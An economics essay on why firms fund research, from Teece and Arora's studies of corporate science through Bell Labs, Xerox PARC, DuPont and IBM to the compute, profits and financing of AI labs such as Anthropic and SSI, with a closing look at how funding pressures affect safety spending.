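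Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why innovators so often fail to profit while their imitators and customers do well. He argued that when an idea is easy to copy, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from the idea, such as factories, sales staff or existing customers. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a later version of the paper, uses the CT scanner as an example. EMI, a British company better known for its records, developed the scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance as well as the machine, and General Electric was already in the medical equipment business. General Electric overtook EMI, which gave up making scanners within about eight years.

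### Evidence from company research papers

If these theories are right, a firm should do more research when it can use the results itself and less when its rivals can. Arora and colleagues tested this with a sample of 3,807 listed manufacturing firms and about 800,000 scientific papers that employees of American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the invention had used the research. They measured a firm's use of its own research by citations from its own patents, and spillovers by citations from other firms' patents. They gave a spillover citation more weight if the two firms sold similar products, since those spillovers are the most likely to hurt the firm that did the research.

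They then estimated

$$\ln P_{t} = \beta_1 \ln U_{t-2} + \beta_2 \ln R_{t-2} + \text{controls}$$

where P is the number of papers a firm published in a year, U is the number of citations from its own patents and R is the weighted number from its rivals' patents, both two years earlier. The controls include the firm's past research spending and patents, lasting differences between firms, and changes that affected all firms in the same year.

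The estimates of β₁ and β₂ are 0.069 and −0.076. Doubling a firm's own use of its research is therefore associated with about 5% more papers, and doubling its rivals' use of it with about 5% fewer. Investors seem to have made the same distinction, valuing a firm more highly when its own patents cited its papers and less highly when its rivals' patents did.

The simple estimate for rivals' use may be too small. When a field becomes promising, a firm publishes more and its rivals cite its papers more, which could hide some of the harm from spillovers. Arora and colleagues tried to remove this problem by using research and development tax credits, which differ between American states. A more generous credit makes research cheaper for a firm's rivals, who then patent more and cite the firm's papers more, for reasons unrelated to how promising the field is. When the researchers used only this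 variation, the estimate roughly doubled in size to −0.146. At that estimate, a doubling of rivals' use goes with about 10% fewer papers from the firm.

Even so, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. Tax credits might also help rivals bring out competing products, which could lead a firm to cut its research even if nobody had read its papers. There is no similar correction for a firm's use of its own research, which might be higher at firms that happen to be good at research.

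Research that a firm finds useful tends to be useful to its competitors too. Papers that the firm's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers they didn't cite. A firm therefore can't easily do only research that nobody else will want. But it can still profit if it uses the research enough itself. The estimates imply that about 0.6 citations from its own patents offset one citation from a rival's.

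The effects are modest compared with how much corporate publishing has fallen. Between 1980 and 2015, papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60% in the sample. Rivals became about 350% more likely to cite corporate papers and firms about 150% more likely to cite their own, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in publications. They appear to have multiplied the percentages directly by their estimates, however, which works only for small changes. An increase of 350% means 4.5 times as much use, and

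$$4.5^{-0.146} \approx 0.80$$

so it implies about 20% fewer papers. The increase in firms' own use offsets some of this and leaves a net fall of about 13%, roughly a fifth of what happened.

The study also measures research by the papers firms publish, so a firm that kept doing research but stopped publishing would appear to have cut back. AI labs could also respond to copying by continuing their research without publishing it. The results are therefore better evidence that spillovers discourage open research than that they discourage research altogether.

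### Compute as a complementary asset

In AI, the most important complementary asset is probably compute. A departing employee can explain a new training method in an afternoon, but the new employer may still need an enormous number of chips to use it. If only a few companies have enough compute to use an idea, they could earn a lot from it even if everyone knows how it works. Large labs might therefore have good reason to pay for research even though their ideas are weakly protected.

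This is an inference from Teece's theory, and nobody has measured what share of an idea's value AI labs keep. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the gains from shared methods suggests that useful ideas spread, but it doesn't show who paid for them or who profited. The protection a lab gets from its compute also depends on whether new ideas need compute, replace it or come from using it.

If new methods are useful only in very large training runs, small companies can't do much with a leaked idea. A start-up with a discovery would have to raise a lot of money or sell to a large lab, and would then face Arrow's disclosure problem. Large labs as a group would therefore do well.

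The lab that made the discovery might capture only part of its value, because its large rivals have compute too. If four equally strong labs all learned of an idea immediately, each could expect at most a quarter of its value, and less if competition between them lowered prices for customers. In the example, a 25% share covers the cost of the research only if the chance of success is at least 20%. Labs that rent their compute may also have to share the gains with its owners, who can charge more when a new idea makes their chips more valuable.

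A lab with a very large share of the compute might even have less reason to do research. Suppose it would capture 60% of the value of any idea, whoever found it. At 10% odds, it would expect to receive $1.2 billion from research, which is more than the $1 billion cost. But if half the time somebody else would have found the same idea and let it leak, the lab would expect $0.6 billion without doing any research. Its own research would then add only $0.6 billion, which is less than the cost, so the lab would do better by waiting.

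If a new method achieves the same capability with far less compute, many more companies can use it, and owning a lot of chips protects a lab much less from competitors. Labs would then have to rely on secrecy, a head start, or other complementary assets, such as existing customers. Compute might still help somewhat, because a lab with more of it could use the same method to build a better model.

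Existing profits could also make large labs less keen on such ideas. Arrow found that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because the new profits replace profits the monopolist already has. If a lab earns $4 billion from its current models and a new method would raise this to $6 billion, the lab would gain $2 billion, while a newcomer that could take the whole market with the same method would gain $6 billion.

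Arrow's comparison assumes that only the monopolist can make the invention. This isn't true of frontier labs, and a lab that expects a newcomer to find the method could lose its existing $4 billion by not looking for it. There is also some historical reason to doubt that market power discourages research. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) found that in the 1920s and 1930s the firms likely to invest in research were large, close to the technological frontier and in industries with few competitors.

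If AI systems do the research, so that compute produces ideas, a lab could replace one billion-dollar project with a thousand projects that cost $1 million each. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the lab would expect ten successes and would usually get between 4 and 16. This is close to Arrow's description of a corporation that insures itself. In practice, agents running on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so the projects would not be fully independent and the results would vary more.

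Cheaper and more predictable research would not make the results easier to own. A rival that learned of a successful idea could use it without paying for the failures. Even if the lab kept the idea secret, rivals with similar agents might soon find it themselves. In the earlier five-year example, a lab whose three rivals caught up after a month would keep about 26% of the value.

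## What sustained corporate research laboratories, and what ended them

For much of the twentieth century, a few large American companies ran laboratories whose scientists won Nobel Prizes, even though firms that capture only part of the value of research can be expected to do little of it, especially basic research. Most of these laboratories later closed, shrank or turned to product development. Their history suggests when open-ended research is worth a company's money, and so whether frontier labs would do more of it if progress came to depend on new ideas.

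### Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which in the mid-1950s owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology. If Bell Labs improved any part of the network, some part of AT&T would benefit.

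The government limited AT&T's profits through rate-of-return regulation, under which a company may charge customers enough to cover its costs plus a set return on its capital. Suppose a telephone company has costs of $900 million and regulators allow it a profit of $70 million, so it can collect $970 million from customers. If it spends another $20 million on research and regulators accept the expense, it can collect $990 million. Its profit is $70 million either way, so customers pay for the research even if it fails.

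Watzinger and colleagues think this gave AT&T little reason to cut research. AT&T and its subsidiaries spent only 2–3% of their turnover on research and development between 1966 and 1982, but their turnover was very large. Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950. About a third were professional scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of all those in the United States. By 1965, Bell Labs had 15,000 employees.

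When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electric communication, so the lab's first head of research planned to cover everything from metallurgy to psychology. Much of what the company invented went unused. Government investigators reported in 1934 that AT&T and its subsidiaries used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents they owned or controlled.

This breadth helped Bell Labs invent the transistor in 1947. Purdue University and General Electric had also tried to make electronic devices from solid materials, but Arora and colleagues, in their history of American innovation, argue that only Bell Labs had the necessary mix of physicists, metallurgists and chemists. Its parent company had made radar parts during the Second World War, which had taught its metallurgists how to purify semiconductors and add traces of other elements to them. Andrew Odlyzko, a former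 Bell Labs researcher, thought the laboratory's loose connection to the telephone business also mattered, because it gave researchers real problems to work on without pressure for quick answers.

### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949, the US government accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market and sued to separate it from Western Electric. The Department of Defense lobbied on AT&T's behalf because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and let other American companies use its 7,820 existing patents for free.

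Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how much Bell's control of its patents had held back other inventors. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had received as many citations from later patents before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. The increase began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954 and companies expected a settlement.

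Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not start citing them more, so it is unlikely that Bell's fields simply became more popular at that time.

Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Almost none of it was in telecommunications, where AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric, so competitors that could use the patents for free had hardly anyone to sell to.

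Bell Labs continued its research after the decree. Its inventors built on their own earlier patents a little less and concentrated more on telecommunications, but AT&T's research spending kept pace with its revenue. AT&T could give its discoveries away because telephone customers still paid for the research and most of the companies that benefited were in industries it could not enter. Spillovers matter much less to a firm whose income does not depend on keeping its discoveries to itself.

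A second antitrust case took away much of that security. In 1984, AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that the breakup increased American telecommunications patents by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Patents from AT&T and its former subsidiaries fell by about 24%, although their most important inventions did not become less common. The monopoly that supported Bell Labs therefore seems to have reduced invention in the industry overall.

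But patents are a poor measure of basic research. In 1996, AT&T moved Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, which had to compete for its income. Arora and colleagues count about 1,420 scientific papers a year from Lucent in the 1990s and about 750 a year in the 2000s.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox also did its best-known research while it dominated its main market. Chester Carlson invented the copying process behind its machines in 1937, and Xerox brought it to market in 1950. Few other companies were interested at the time, so Xerox could patent a range of related techniques and keep most of the benefits for over two decades.

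In the 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, created the laser printer, the Ethernet system for connecting computers, and the first personal computer with a graphical interface. Other companies made most of the money from the personal computer. Steve Jobs visited in 1979, and Apple used many of PARC's ideas in the Lisa and Macintosh. Charles Simonyi, who had developed PARC's word processor, left for Microsoft, where he oversaw the Office programs. PARC had gained from spillovers too, since it hired many researchers from a government-funded group at the Stanford Research Institute that had already developed the mouse and an early form of the graphical interface.

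Xerox made a great deal of money from the laser printer, which was developed at PARC and was close to its copier business. Arora and colleagues conclude that such inventions repaid the cost of PARC, at least for a time. Xerox also missed an enormous opportunity in personal computers, and PARC is a standard example of a company wasting its own research. But a company can profit from research even if it lets most of its discoveries go to others, as long as it keeps enough of the value of one.

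A company can't easily plan for its research to suit its business, since nobody knows beforehand which discoveries will. Xerox later pushed the start-ups that came out of its research to find uses for their technology close to its existing products, which discouraged them from experimenting.

### DuPont and IBM

DuPont expanded its basic research in the late 1940s, after the success of nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene. Antitrust investigators had also convinced its managers that they could not rely on buying technology from others. In the 1960s, its central research department published more papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than MIT and Caltech combined.

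In the 1990s, DuPont's managers began to give more weight to the business potential of research projects. The company published an average of 762 papers a year in that decade and 423 a year in the next. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pressing companies to cut costs, bought into DuPont in 2013, and its central laboratory stopped operating as a research unit in January 2016. Peltz's campaign may have led to the laboratory's end, but its decline had started long before he invested.

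IBM kept its research laboratories but changed what it rewarded. From 1989, its scientists had to earn 25–50% of their performance points through patents. Between 1992 and 2006, IBM's annual output of papers fell from 1,212 to 602, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Ralph Gomory, a former IBM research director, told Arora and colleagues that the company had played down its invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which won a Nobel Prize in 1986, because it feared its share price would fall. Investors apparently took basic research as a sign that IBM was neglecting its business.

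### How far company science declined

These companies were part of a wider trend. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 4,608 listed American firms with about 450,000 scientific papers that their employees wrote between 1980 and 2006. Among firms that published, the average number of papers fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new firms that did little science, but firms already publishing in the early 1980s also cut their papers by about a quarter per decade.

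There are three obvious explanations: research had become less valuable to firms, it had become more expensive, or firms were doing as much as before but keeping the results secret. Arora and colleagues used share prices to distinguish between the first two. If research becomes more expensive, the knowledge firms already have gains value, as existing houses do when building costs rise. If research becomes less useful to firms, that knowledge loses value. Among firms with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s but $295,000 a decade later. The market value associated with patents did not fall.

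They also doubt that secrecy explains much of the decline. The number of papers in the most influential journals, which tend to report basic research, fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential journals hardly changed. A firm trying to hide useful results would be expected to cut its applied papers most. Companies that bought other firms also stopped paying extra for a record of scientific publication. If firms had merely become more secretive about their science, buyers would presumably still have wanted good scientists.

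The evidence from acquisitions is fairly weak. Only 836 of the 26,884 firms in the sample had published anything by the time another company bought them. If small firms were also becoming more secretive, their papers would have become a worse guide to how good their scientists were, and buyers would have had less reason to pay more for firms that published.

Spending figures are more convincing, because a firm that hides its results still reports what the research cost. Basic and applied research made up about 30% of American companies' research and development in 1985 and less than 20% in 2015. Basic research alone fell by about half as a share of private research and development between 1989 and 2007, according to the Brookings Institution. But companies' total spending on research barely changed between 1990 and 2010, while their spending on development grew much more.

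### Why firms withdrew

Science remained at least as useful for invention as before. Companies' patents cited scientific papers more often over the period, and the papers they cited were no older than before. The decline of corporate labs probably had more to do with who did the research and who profited from it.

In the mid-twentieth century, a large company that tried to grow by buying others risked antitrust prosecution, so it had more reason to invent its own products. Enforcement relaxed in the 1980s, and buying start-ups became an easier alternative to running a laboratory. This explanation fits DuPont well but not Bell Labs, which lost its protected income because antitrust enforcement was strict.

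**Shareholder pressure.** IBM worried about its share price, and DuPont faced a campaign by Peltz. But Arora and colleagues found a similar decline in papers published by European firms between 1997 and 2007, about as fast in private companies as in listed ones. Neither stock-market pressure nor a change in American antitrust policy can explain that. The European data cover only ten years and don't include research spending, so they are better evidence that neither cause alone produced the decline than that neither contributed.

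**Globalisation.** *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that greater competition from Chinese imports was associated with less science and more patents. Firms that had narrowed their range of businesses published much less, as Nelson's argument about diversified companies would predict. The published version leaves out both tests and treats these causes as open questions. Other researchers disagree about whether Chinese competition increased or reduced innovation. IBM's papers peaked in 1992, well before the largest growth in Chinese imports.

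**University research.** Universities' share of American research grew from about 24% in 1985 to 34% in 2015, and a 1980 law let them own patents on government-funded discoveries. Companies could increasingly buy or license ideas instead of producing them. In a survey of American firms, 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product came from outside the firm.

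The drug industry is a useful test of this last explanation. It had more university research to draw on than almost any other industry, because government funding for medical research grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015. Yet drug companies published more papers over this period, though not in the most influential journals. Good outside research evidently doesn't always replace a company's own. Drug companies also have unusually effective patents, and they need scientific evidence to persuade regulators and doctors.

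This suggests that appropriability, a company's ability to capture the profits from its research, is an important part of the explanation. Odlyzko compared Xerox's long head start in copying with IBM's experience in superconductors. After IBM researchers announced a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, groups at several universities and Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks. Even if the field had become commercially important, IBM would have had to share the profits with the owners of patents on those later discoveries.

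### Corporate AI laboratories

Google built the closest modern equivalent to Bell Labs. It bought neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013 and the British company DeepMind in 2014. By 2018, it employed more than 1,700 AI researchers, including those at its own laboratory, Google Brain. Arora and colleagues doubt that a university or a start-up could have matched Google's work. The company had a private collection of 300 million labelled images when one of the largest public collections had about a million, and its engineers designed special chips for neural networks. Its 2016 paper on machine translation had 31 authors, many of them leading researchers in different fields.

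In 2013, Facebook, now Meta, founded a laboratory called FAIR, which published its research and gave away much of its software. This openness made commercial sense for companies that owned the data and computers needed to profit from advances in AI, whoever made them. Research by large companies was also unusually useful to inventors. These companies wrote 12% of the papers at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2018, but 32% of the papers that patents cited.

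Google's and Meta's AI laboratories moved closer to products once AI models became a competitive business. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined laboratory builds the Gemini models. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, including some at FAIR. But open-ended work continued, and two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

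### The end of Microsoft's AI Frontiers

Research and scaling conflicted more directly at Microsoft in 2026. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, had helped found the AI Frontiers group inside Microsoft Research in 2023. *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford 2026) explains that a researcher working alone could no longer test a clever idea quickly or convincingly enough to compete with other laboratories. Many of the group's 50 or so members worked on AI agents, but some in New York looked for new fundamental methods, such as different training objectives and architectures.

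In September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the start-up Inflection. Langford describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He left because he could not get his group's innovations used or even seriously considered, and he believes the other founding leaders came to similar conclusions. He chose not to return to Microsoft Research, partly because he thought the company was unlikely to use his work.

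This is the view of one participant whose research lost out, and Microsoft's managers might describe the decision differently. Langford concedes that larger models make better predictions and that, for a business, "returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research". He also knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build systems for training models, which is a good reason to combine teams.

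Langford replies that research can still be worth much more than it costs. Experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suggest that a variant of one of his group's architectures might perform as well as an ordinary model twice its size. If that holds for the largest models, it could save the industry a huge amount of money. But Microsoft might still hesitate to fund such research, because a competitor was already testing a similar method and Microsoft would probably have kept only part of the savings.

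### Which conditions hold at frontier labs

The older laboratories did best when their parent companies had secure profits, many possible uses for a discovery, patient managers and weak rivals. Frontier labs have only some of these advantages.

| Condition | Older laboratories | Frontier labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure profits | AT&T had a regulated monopoly, and Xerox dominated copying | Google has large profits from search advertising; OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a much more competitive market |
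| Many uses for a discovery | AT&T and DuPont had many related products | A better general-purpose model can improve almost everything a lab sells |
| Patience | Strong at Bell Labs; declined at DuPont and IBM in the 1990s | Probably varies between labs; Langford found little at Microsoft AI |
| Weak rivals | Xerox had copying almost to itself for two decades | Several labs can understand and use the same ideas |

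Secure profits alone are not enough to sustain a corporate research laboratory. Microsoft gave up AI Frontiers even though it is one of the most profitable companies in the world. AT&T had little to gain by moving money out of research because regulators limited its profits, whereas Microsoft can keep whatever it earns by moving research money into something with a more reliable return.

Discoveries can also earn money faster in AI than in the older industries. Xerography took 13 years to get from invention to market. Merck's researchers discovered the cholesterol drug lovastatin in 1978, but Merck could not sell it until 1987. OpenAI was charging for its first reasoning model, o1, on the day it announced it in September 2024. A lab whose new methods earn money this quickly doesn't need investors who will wait ten years.

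But rivals can be just as quick. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's. In the earlier example of the $20 billion idea, a lab with a four-month lead over three equal rivals would keep about 30% of the value, below the 50% it needed to break even.

The older laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how AI labs would treat a promising new training method, which could be in a product within months. They are a better guide to how AI labs would treat research with no clear route to a product, such as the study of how neural networks learn, which would require much the same patience as AT&T needed for solid-state physics.

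Open-ended research may also be harder to protect in AI because it uses the same equipment as the rest of the business. A large AI experiment uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model, whereas a physicist at Bell Labs did not tie up telephone lines that customers wanted. Langford says a shortage of compute often held his group back. When chips are scarce, an experiment also costs a lab the money those chips could have earned elsewhere, so research can become more expensive just as the lab's products become more successful.

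## How AI labs would be funded

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, and copier sales paid for Xerox's research. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them, so they have raised much of their money from outside investors. The terms they get depend partly on how well investors can predict what their money will buy.

### Debt, equity and uncertain research

Lenders receive the same fixed payments even if a project does extremely well, so they care mostly about the chance of repayment. Shareholders own part of the company, so for them one enormous success can make up for many failures.

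Suppose a lender could safely earn 5% elsewhere and would recover nothing from a failed project. To break even on a loan of $1 billion, the lender must ask for a repayment, in billions of dollars, of

$$R = \frac{1.05}{q}$$

where q is the chance that the lab can pay. If q is 98%, the repayment is $1.07 billion, an interest rate of about 7%. If q is 10%, it is $10.5 billion, an interest rate of 950%. In the earlier example of a $20 billion idea, a lab that kept 75% of the value would receive $15 billion if its research succeeded. The lender would take 70% of this and get nothing if the research failed, which is much the same as owning 70% of the project. Investors in very uncertain research therefore usually buy shares. A fund can also spread its money over many companies. If it backs thirty independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is only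 about 4%.

Debt can still pay for a research lab's chips, because a lender can sell them if the lab fails. If the chips in the example would still be worth $500 million after a failure, the repayment the lender needs at 10% odds of success falls from $10.5 billion to $6 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to borrow about $36 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease. The chip designer Broadcom would protect the main lenders against some of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. As of June 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Such protection would matter most if new ideas replaced compute across the industry, because chips would lose value just as the labs renting them had trouble paying.

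### Staged payments in biotechnology

Biotechnology investors also pay for research that usually fails, but they rarely have to pay for all of it at once. A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Investors can wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next.

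The table shows how much this can save. The figures are invented.

| Phase | Cost | Chance that the drug gets this far | Chance of passing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 100% | 50% | $10 million |
| 2 | $30 million | 50% | 30% | $15 million |
| 3 | $160 million | 15% | 60% | $24 million |
| Total | $200 million | | 9% | $49 million |

Investors would spend about $2.2 billion per successful drug if they had to pay the full $200 million for every drug, but about $540 million if they stopped funding each drug when it failed.

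AI labs can test a new method on small models first, but investors who relied on such a test might have abandoned the Transformer, because its advantage grew with compute. More thorough tests cost more, and research into how neural networks learn may go years without producing anything an outsider can measure. However, an AI experiment may take weeks, whereas a drug trial takes years, and a lab can start selling a successful model immediately.

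Drug trials also make investors care about safety. A drug that harms too many patients in phase 1 will not reach phase 2, and its investors lose their money. No regulator has to approve a new training method before a lab scales it up, so an AI investor can pay for the next stage without asking whether the last one was safe.

Clear checkpoints do not guarantee funding, however. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) reports that technology companies were going public successfully in 2025 while biotechnology companies struggled, and that AI was driving the growth of venture capital. Investors will evidently fund research without good checkpoints if they expect large enough rewards.

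### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic is the best-documented example of funding for scale-led progress, because it published its accounts when it filed to sell shares in October 2026 and updated them on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The figure for the previous quarter was $11.6 billion, and for the third quarter of 2025 it was only $1.4 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

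Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 60% of its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes all of this as spending on computing and infrastructure. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a smaller figure for Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending in those months, including the cost of serving customers, so the $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other costs.

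Anthropic has committed to much larger spending in the future, with signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the main cloud contracts in the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, except for capacity never delivered |
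| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three suppliers their minimum payments even if it uses less compute than it expected. By November, the minimum owed to Google had risen to $121.3 billion.

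AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or can be canceled, which leaves about $682 billion that is harder to escape. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the payments due before 2031 at $447.5 billion, including $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026. The rest averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

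Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to spend. According to Sacra, Anthropic has $13.8 billion in revenue under contract but not yet earned, about 1.5% of its spending commitments. Most customers pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

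These contracts are only partly a bet on scaling laws. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. A lab can move chips between these uses, so Anthropic could still pay its suppliers if larger training runs stopped helping, as long as customers kept buying its existing models.

### Why a lab accepts fixed payments

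Short-term compute gives a lab flexibility, but Anthropic said it "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching donations.

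A simple example shows when long contracts are worth the risk. Suppose a lab expects revenue of $120 billion a year. It needs $100 billion of compute to serve customers and do research, and spends $20 billion on everything else. It can sign fixed contracts, or pay 30% more for compute it can reduce in line with its revenue.

| Annual revenue | Result with fixed compute | Result with flexible compute |
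|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | Breaks even | Loses $30 billion |
| $90 billion | Loses $30 billion | Loses $27.5 billion |
| $60 billion | Loses $60 billion | Loses $25 billion |

If revenue will either stay at $120 billion or fall to $60 billion, the fixed contracts are cheaper on average unless the chance of a fall exceeds about 46%. A lab that might go bankrupt after a $60 billion loss would want flexible compute even if a fall were much less likely. Better forecasts of progress can therefore support larger commitments, if revenue follows progress.

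A lab's revenue also depends on its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were less useful relative to those of OpenAI and others. If progress came from unpredictable discoveries, a lab could fall behind like this without making an obvious mistake, and it would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

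### What happens when progress becomes uncertain

The lab in the example could survive a bad year if it had enough cash. With fixed compute and $200 billion in reserve, it could lose $30 billion a year for more than six years, or $60 billion a year for a little over three. Its other costs would total only $20 billion, so cutting them could not save it. But managers under pressure would probably cut them anyway, and they include safety researchers' salaries and outside tests.

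Fixed payments also make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a new model would bring in $4 billion of revenue in its first three months and use $2 billion of compute. A lab that rents compute only as needed loses $2 billion by waiting three months. A lab that has to pay for the compute anyway loses $4 billion, unless it can find another good use for the chips.

If customers leave and chips stand idle, a lab can use the chips for safety research on its models at almost no extra cost. A fall in demand could make safety research that needs a lot of compute cheaper, even while it puts safety researchers' jobs at risk. But the lab could also use the idle chips to look for its next big idea, and it would have a strong reason to do so if it owed tens of billions of dollars.

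A lab with contracts for compute would also have reason to favour ideas that need a lot of it. A method that gave every company the same results with a tenth of the chips could help the lab's competitors and leave the lab with contracts for compute it no longer needed. The lab might still develop such a method for fear that somebody else would, but it would gain less from it than a rival with no contracts.

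Anthropic is far from this position. Its available funds at the end of September were about twice the payments due over the following year, even without the money from its share sale. From spring 2027, it could also cancel the SpaceXAI contracts, which Zinner expects to cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

### Safe Superintelligence and the neolabs

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised money very differently, without having a product. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Less than a year later, it had reportedly raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation (Shanthi M, *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*, 2025). Suppose an investor at that valuation thought SSI had a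 5% chance of success and would otherwise be worth nothing. To break even on average, the investor would have needed SSI to be worth $640 billion if it succeeded.

In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and that the start-up would increase its compute roughly tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* puts the investment at a reported $5 billion and quotes Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI still had not released a commercial product.

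This looks like staged funding. Investors first paid for a small team to look for ideas, and a larger sum followed when the founder said the team had found something. But nobody outside the deal can tell how good the research is, because SSI has not published the results that persuaded Nvidia. Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, so it may recover some of its money through sales even if the research fails. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence of a breakthrough than the same sum from an investor that doesn't sell to SSI.

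The deal suggests that SSI's ideas need compute. SSI was founded on the belief that research matters more than scale, but it wanted ten times as many resources once it had a method to test. If other research labs follow the same path, making progress through new ideas may only postpone heavy spending on compute.

The press uses the term "neolabs" for start-ups like SSI that raise large sums for AI research before they have a product. One investor's count puts their total funding since 2024 at $94.3 billion across 119 firms, an average of about $790 million. This figure is rough at best, because there is no agreed definition of a neolab and investors benefit when a sector they have backed looks large. The total is less than one and a half times what Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026.

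In *The AI Neolab Wild West*, the venture capital firm NEA expects neolabs to produce the next generation of very large returns, partly because established companies will pay high prices for technology they can't build quickly enough themselves. NEA profits from investing in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in this view. If NEA is right about the buyers, many neolabs will become part of larger companies, whose managers will decide how much to spend on safety.

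### How funding could change safety spending

**Spare money could protect safety work.** A lab with plenty of cash can pay for tests and still cover its bills while it waits for the results. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion funding round in May, it said it expected the money to advance its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and to pay for more compute and products. This is evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show how much of the money went to safety.

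Safety researchers may be short of compute rather than money. Anthropic had over $100 billion in the third quarter and was still paying high prices for short-term compute. When chips are scarce, safety teams compete with customers for them, so even a rich lab can be reluctant to give its safety researchers more compute.

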